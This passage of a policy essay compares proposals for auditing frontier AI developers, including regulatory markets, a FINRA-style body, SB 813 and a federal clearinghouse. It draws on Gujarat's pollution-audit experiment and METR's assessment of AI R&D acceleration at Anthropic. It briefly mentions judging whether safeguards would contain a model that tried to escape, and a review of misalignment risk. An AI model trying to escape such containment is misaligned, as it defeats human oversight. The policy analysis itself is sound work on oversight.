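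Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every situation. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes a government registry of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence about each model's size, training data, testing and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. The registry would be fairly cheap because it would impose no tests. Its staff would learn some of what they need to know to supervise private regulators, though the information would still come from developers.

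### A self-regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it through fees, and the SEC supervises it. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so they can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

AI companies and lawmakers support creating an AI equivalent of FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokerage firms, according to Frazier (2026) in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Accredited evaluators would test frontier models before release and monitor them afterwards. The new private body would update the tests as models changed, while a federal agency would review the most important standards and have the final say on blocking a release.

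Frazier doubts that the private body would stay in charge for long. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the government's power held in reserve. SEC chairman William O. Douglas compared that power to a shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC approval or review of more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The private bodies kept much of the daily work, but the SEC increasingly controlled how they did it.

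The US Constitution also generally prevents Congress from giving a private body power over unwilling companies without close public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private body that could stop a company from releasing an AI model would face the same objection. Congress could address it by adding appeals and agency reviews, but these would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. The agency would also need staff who could review technical decisions.

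Frazier would instead create several smaller bodies, each under an agency with expertise in its subject. A body for hacking risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISSI, which Frazier calls by its former name, CAISI, would decide which models the system covered and set minimum standards for testing. Any decision to fine a company or block a model would rest with a federal agency or be subject to prompt review by one.

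Competition between testing bodies might produce better tests, and an agency could find the lenient bodies by comparing their results. Frazier acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient one. Having several bodies would also give up one of FINRA's main advantages, that brokers have no real alternative to it. Minimum standards could limit these problems, but CAISSI would have to enforce them, and the $10 million it gets from Congress supports only about 22 people.

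### Licensed verifiers and a clearinghouse

In 2025 California considered SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney to create a voluntary scheme in which the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill did not pass that year. The legal protection would have encouraged developers to take part, but it would also have given them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, just as lower capital requirements give insurers a reason to prefer a generous rating.

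Congress could also override state schemes like this one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill that would have displaced significant parts of state AI law.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would limit companies' choice of auditor more than the other proposals. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It argues that safety claims about AI now rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose, but this overlooks the tests by AISI and CAISI.

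| Proposal | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | The AI company, from a licensed group | The AI company | The government |
| Single body like FINRA | Nobody; one body covers the industry | The industry, through fees | A federal agency |
| Smaller bodies for each risk | Possibly the company, where bodies compete | Frazier does not say | The agency responsible for that risk |
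| California's SB 813 | The developer | Probably the developer | The attorney general |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |

Voluntary fees are the clearinghouse's main weakness. A company that expected a bad result could stay out, and one that got a bad result might leave and stop paying. The clearinghouse would then have a reason to please its largest contributors, even though no auditor depended on them directly. Voluntary fees looked just as unreliable for Florida's public hurricane model. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would avoid both problems.

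Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and reduced the weight given to their expertise. CAISSI's troubles with the White House support their concern. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president could pressure the officials who assigned the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would leave those officials with less to decide.

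### What can be copied from Gujarat

The experiment in Gujarat is still the best evidence on whether companies should choose and pay their assessors. Pollution auditors there reported far more honestly once researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of their readings.

A clearinghouse would come closest to copying the Gujarat experiment, because it would assign the auditors and pool the fees. In a regulatory market, the government would license and audit the assessors, but the company would still choose and pay its own, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the results can't show whether assignment and pooled fees would work without repeat checks, and Congress would be taking a risk if it funded them without those checks.

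Repeating the tests would also be harder for AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. Two honest teams can get different results from one AI model because one has better tools or spends more time on the test. Chance matters too. Suppose an auditor reports that a model completed 30% of 40 hacking tasks, and a second team using 40 similar tasks gets 45%. The standard error of the difference is

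√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) = 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points.

A gap of 15 points or more would appear by chance about one time in six, so it would be weak evidence that the auditor was lenient. With 400 tasks each, the standard error would fall to 3.4 points, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The clearinghouse could therefore use repeat checks for large, standardised tests. Repeat checks would be less useful for judging whether a company's safeguards would contain a model that tried to escape, because that judgement depends on expert opinion as well as measurements.

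The plants in Gujarat also had to meet a legal limit on pollution, and a court had ordered them to hire auditors. Under the EU's code and the American state laws, AI companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and under the clearinghouse proposal they could avoid the audit.

There are too few frontier developers to split into two groups and repeat the experiment. A clearinghouse could still randomly assign auditors to individual models, have a second team repeat some tests, and look for auditors whose results are consistently more favourable than other auditors'.

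### METR's work at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that already assesses AI companies without a licence. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It still depends on the companies for access to their models, which they let it use for free.

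From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and headcount, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 staff. It withheld a few items it thought too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews, according to passages from METR's report quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

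METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but that other analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the recent acceleration, although it was much less certain of this.

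In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. KSL reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

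Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement may have been accurate, and a penalty for false statements might not have applied. An official who saw only the public version would have had no reason to suspect that the private estimate was so close to two. METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic showed it both.

Despite the understatement, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

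METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

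Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drove the speedup would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a government official bound to secrecy. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies have a right to see information held by auditors as well as by companies. With that right, an official could have checked METR's reasoning without publishing Anthropic's secrets.

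### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' conflict-of-interest rules would probably force METR to withdraw.

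METR's publications suggest that these ties haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The November findings came out weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could have harmed the company. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic could have vetoed it but had made no redactions and had not caused them to change their conclusions.

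Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and METR can't require it to continue. An assessor in that position can publish an unwelcome finding, but it may worry that it won't get the same access next time.

Anthropic has since given METR stronger terms for a separate project. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly if it thinks the company has redacted too much.

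Anthropic compares this to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. A bank supervisor chooses its own examiners and has a legal right to send them in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR can meet the financial condition because donors support it. A commercial assessor would find that harder unless someone other than the company paid its fees.

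A public body could also have afforded METR's study. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, which is about half a year of one person's work. At about $454,000 a year per post, a figure based on the Institute for Progress's estimate, the same work would have cost CAISI about $240,000, or 2.4% of the $10 million it gets from Congress. This excludes the considerable time Anthropic's staff spent collecting data for METR. Even so, CAISI would have had more trouble getting the data and permission to publish than finding the money.

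### Hundreds of public staff, or a private market

METR's study covered one question at one company. Similar work on four major risks at six companies, twice a year, would require 48 assessments and about 25 full-time staff. At CAISSI's estimated cost per post, those staff would cost $11.5 million a year, slightly more than Congress gives CAISSI for all its work.

Stein and colleagues think public bodies need far more people than that, perhaps hundreds of auditing staff in a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU. They recommend that officials, or experts they appoint, carry out the tests that require access to a model's inner workings or involve national security, because a mistake in these tests could do great harm. Private firms could handle most audits of management and security, along with standardised tests that need only ordinary user access.

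They reached that figure by scaling the number of auditing staff at regulators of comparable industries to the size of the US AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. They also assumed that testing for a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people, compared with two and a half in METR's study. They call the estimate rough and acknowledge that testing doesn't necessarily grow with the industry's revenue, since a company that doubles its sales of one model doesn't need twice as many tests.

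A staff of 200 would cost about $91 million a year at CAISSI's estimated cost per post. A levy to cover that would have taken about 0.36% of the industry's 2024 revenue. That is about six times the share of premiums that US states spend on regulating insurers, but few AI companies would find it hard to pay.

Recruiting 200 people would be harder than funding them. A private assessor is not bound by civil-service pay scales and can hire foreign specialists whom the EU's AI Office must turn away. It can also change its tests without formal rule-making. Frazier argues that technical standards could then keep up with new models, while the slower procedures would apply only when the government wanted to block a release or impose a serious penalty.

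AISI's success in hiring technical staff weakens the argument that the public sector can't recruit them. A government might still not be able to find several hundred such people quickly, but private assessors would be hiring from the same small group. SecureBio, for example, has contracts with CAISI and the EU and is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. A large private market could make it harder for public bodies to keep the staff they need to supervise it.

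Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts whom they can appoint quickly under standing agreements. Britain's FCA has a similar panel for its skilled person reviews. Such a pool would let an AI regulator bring in specialists for a few months without matching their salaries permanently. If the regulator paid them from a levy, companies would bear the cost without choosing who tested their models.
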